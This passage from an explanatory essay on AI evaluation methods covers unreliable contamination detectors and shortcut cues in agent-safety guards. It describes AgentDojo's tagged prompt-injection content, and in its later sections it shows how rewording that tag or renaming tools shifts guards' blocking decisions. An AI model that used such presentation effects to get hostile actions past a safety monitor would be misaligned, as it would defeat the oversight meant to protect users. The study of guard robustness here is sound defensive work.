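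OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, partly because the same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, a problem the contamination check had not revealed.

Outsiders without access to a model's training data often rely on statistical detectors of contamination, which are less dependable evidence than a model reciting a solution. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three of these detectors on 25 models in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 checks, or 60 percent. The paper's tables show that the model had not trained on the material in about 220 of the checks, so a detector that always answered "not trained on" would have been right more often. Because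 that detector would never find contamination, the kinds of error matter more than the overall percentage.

One detector, LLM Dataset Inference, checks whether suspect texts are more predictable to a model than similar texts it was not trained on. With well-matched comparison texts, it was right in 28 of 32 checks. But it wrongly flagged parts of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as training data for the OLMo 2 models. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the comparison texts came from a part of each benchmark with a different style or difficulty, but they didn't test this. They could have randomly split texts that the models weren't trained on and compared the halves. If the explanation is right, the false alarms should then disappear.

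Zarzecki and colleagues did test their explanation for another detector's failures. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a language model to write the comparison texts, and it was right in only 12 of 32 checks. A simple classifier could easily tell the artificial texts from the real ones, so they thought that 2,000 texts were too few to train the model to write convincingly. When they repeated the checks with texts from a model trained on far more data, the classifier could barely tell them from real ones, and the detector was right 23 times, compared with 16 for always answering "not trained on". The result supports their explanation, but the detector still missed all the training on two of the four sources, so lack of data wasn't the only problem.

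The third detector, CoDeC, checks whether showing a model one text from a dataset makes it less confident about another text from the same dataset. It could distinguish broad types of training material, but it couldn't tell which part of a benchmark a model had trained on.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) notes that researchers usually report two problems together: poorly matched comparison texts and samples too small to show an effect. It helps to separate them because poorly matched texts can cause false alarms, while small samples tend to cause missed contamination, so finding nothing in a small sample is very weak evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

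Overlap between training data and test items is hard to detect even with access to the training data. *TRACER* (2026) reports that existing methods for comparing coding benchmarks with training tasks found only 17 to 58 percent of the overlapping pairs. If a training task has a 50 percent chance of overlapping with a test item, and a method with no false alarms finds no overlap, that chance falls to about 30 percent with the best of these methods and only to about 45 percent with the worst. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result that depends on the method and the auditor's access, not as evidence that the training data were clean.

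### Shortcuts in safety tests

A guard can also do well on a test by relying on an accidental feature of it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, describe a three-step audit for this. They check whether a simple cue predicts the labels, then whether the guard's decisions correlate with the cue, and then whether the decisions change when they edit only the cue. Each step gives a reason to try the next, but only the edit can show that the cue affects the guard.

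The audit covered records of AI agents using tools. One set comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter hostile instructions in the material they read. The set has 1,220 steps, 352 of them unsafe. A tag reading "INFORMATION" surrounds the hostile text and appears in the record of every unsafe step, but also in 321 of the 868 safe ones. A rule that flags a step if the tag is present and the tool's name begins with one of 11 words, such as "send" or "delete", has an F1 score of 0.802.

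An even simpler method memorises whether each tool was usually safe or unsafe in the training examples. It scored 0.901 when training and test steps came from the same four areas of work, such as banking, and 0.495 when the researchers held out each area in turn. Only 17 percent of the steps used a tool that also appeared in another area, and the method labelled every unfamiliar tool safe. These results show that a guard could score well on a random split without understanding the actions, but they do not show that any guard does so.

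The other set, from AgentHarm, contains harmful and harmless tasks. Labelling all 731 steps unsafe gives an F1 of 0.836, because 72 percent of them are unsafe. TS-Guard, a guard for tool calls, scored 0.902 when every step counted equally, but 0.719 when every task counted equally. Harmful tasks had about seven steps each and harmless ones fewer than two, so weighting steps equally makes each harmful task count for much more than a harmless one.

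The fall from 0.902 to 0.719 doesn't mean that TS-Guard is bad at telling safe from unsafe. When every task counts equally, labelling everything unsafe would score only about 0.54, so TS-Guard's lead over that method is larger than before. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe steps, rose slightly from 0.754 to 0.776. It also usually gave the same tool call a higher risk score in an unsafe context than in a safe one, so it wasn't relying on the tool alone.

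For the second step of the audit, Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared how seven guards treated safe AgentDojo steps with and without the tag. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to act as a guard, blocked 74 percent of the steps with the tag and less than 1 percent of those without it. But the steps with the tag also contain hostile text and differ in other ways, and any of these differences could make a guard more cautious.

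They then chose 64 steps with the tag, half of them safe, and edited them. One edit changed the tag to "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT", and another replaced the tools' names with meaningless codes but kept their descriptions. They also made a placebo version that changed only the spacing of the data. Haiku judged every version three times. It blocked all the unsafe steps each time, so the edits affected only false alarms.

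| Version | Safe steps blocked | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.1% | 73.4% |
| Tag reworded | 36.5% | 81.8% |
| Tool names replaced | 76.0% | 62.0% |
| Both edits | 47.9% | 76.0% |
| Only spacing changed | 50.0% | 75.0% |

The placebo measures how much Haiku's verdicts change when nothing important has changed. With the placebo's effect subtracted, rewording the tag lowered blocking across all 64 steps by 6.8 points (95 percent range 1.6 to 12.8), and replacing the tool names raised it by 13.0 points (4.9 to 21.7). Haiku's accuracy on the same 64 actions therefore varied by almost 20 points depending on how the test presented them.

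It is less clear that Haiku was making a mistake. The new tag labels the outside text as untrusted, which is useful information, and a guard may reasonably be more cautious about a tool with a meaningless name. Nobody checked independently that the right answers stayed the same after the edits. Haiku also blocked fewer steps with the reworded tag, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that the tag made it more cautious.

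The effect also didn't carry over to other guards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had blocked safe steps with the tag about 10 points more often than those without it, but rewording the tag didn't change its overall blocking rate. Replacing the tool names raised the rate by only one point, no more than the placebo did. A compressed version of TS-Guard changed its decision on 3 of the 64 steps when the tag changed. An auditor who stopped at the second step of the audit would have suspected that Luna relied on the tag, and testing only Haiku might have led them to assume the problem affected guards in general.

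### Turning a diagnosis into evidence

Exploratory diagnosis is necessary because nobody can plan a test for a cause they haven't thought of. Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose Haiku for their experiment because it had the strongest association with the tag in a search of seven guards. OpenAI began its audit after noticing that scores had stalled. A plausible diagnosis is also enough to justify a repair that takes little work. If the household engineers suspect that stories cause their guard's errors, they can add stories to the training data and check the results on the development set, losing a day's work if they are wrong.

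The engineers need stronger evidence before telling customers that fiction was the guard's main weakness. Preregistration helps by having them publish a dated plan before they collect new data. The plan states the hypothesis, how they will choose the scenarios, what they will measure and which result would count against the hypothesis. They then can't search through twenty features and present the most striking one as what they had expected.

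Demirkiran and Ernstberger fixed their 64 steps and edits before running the new tests, so they couldn't pick examples that gave the result they wanted. But they had already seen the labels and the guards' earlier decisions, and they point out that their study was not preregistered. They therefore describe their ranges as exploratory.

Under the plan for the household guard, an outside author might write 200 new harmful requests, each in three versions: plain, within a story, and after an unrelated introduction as long as the story. The introduction controls for length, since the guard may have trouble with any long prompt. The engineers predict that the guard will miss more requests in stories than after introductions, and agree to drop their explanation if the 95 percent range for the difference includes zero.

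Suppose the guard misses 10 requests when they are plain, 14 with the introduction and 36 as stories. If it misses 26 only as stories and 4 only with the introduction, the miss rates for those two versions differ by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5. The engineers can now claim that this kind of story makes their guard miss more requests, and that length explains little of the effect. But stories don't explain all the failures in the original test. If the guard had missed stories there as rarely as other prompts, it would still have missed about 23 of the 500 prompts instead of 40.

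The experiment doesn't show that a repair works, either. Preregistration can't correct wrong labels or make the requests resemble what users send, and a team could register several plans and publish only the one that succeeded. If the difference had been 2 points, the engineers would still have needed to publish it. They could then have searched the 600 results for a better explanation, but they would have needed new prompts to test it.
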